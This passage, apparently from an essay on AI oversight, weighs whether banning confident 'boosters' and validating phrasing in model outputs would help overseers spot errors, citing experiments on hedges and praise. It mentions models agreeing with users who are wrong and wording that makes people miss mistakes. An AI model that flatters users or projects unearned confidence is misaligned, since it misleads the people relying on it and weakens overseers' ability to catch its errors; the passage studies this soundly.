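Supporters of a ban can reply that changing the wording is enough if the wording is what misleads people, and there is some evidence for this. Randomly placed hedges made people accept fewer wrong medical answers, and boosters made people report fewer errors in the same reasoning, although the model's judgment was the same in each version. A ban on boosters could therefore help overseers even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

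The reply is weaker for praise, because in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, validation influenced people just as much when the tone was neutral. A sensible ban would therefore focus on boosters and empty signposts. The developer would also need to check whether the model had become less likely to agree with users who are wrong, using the same prompts. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers catch more errors after such a ban.
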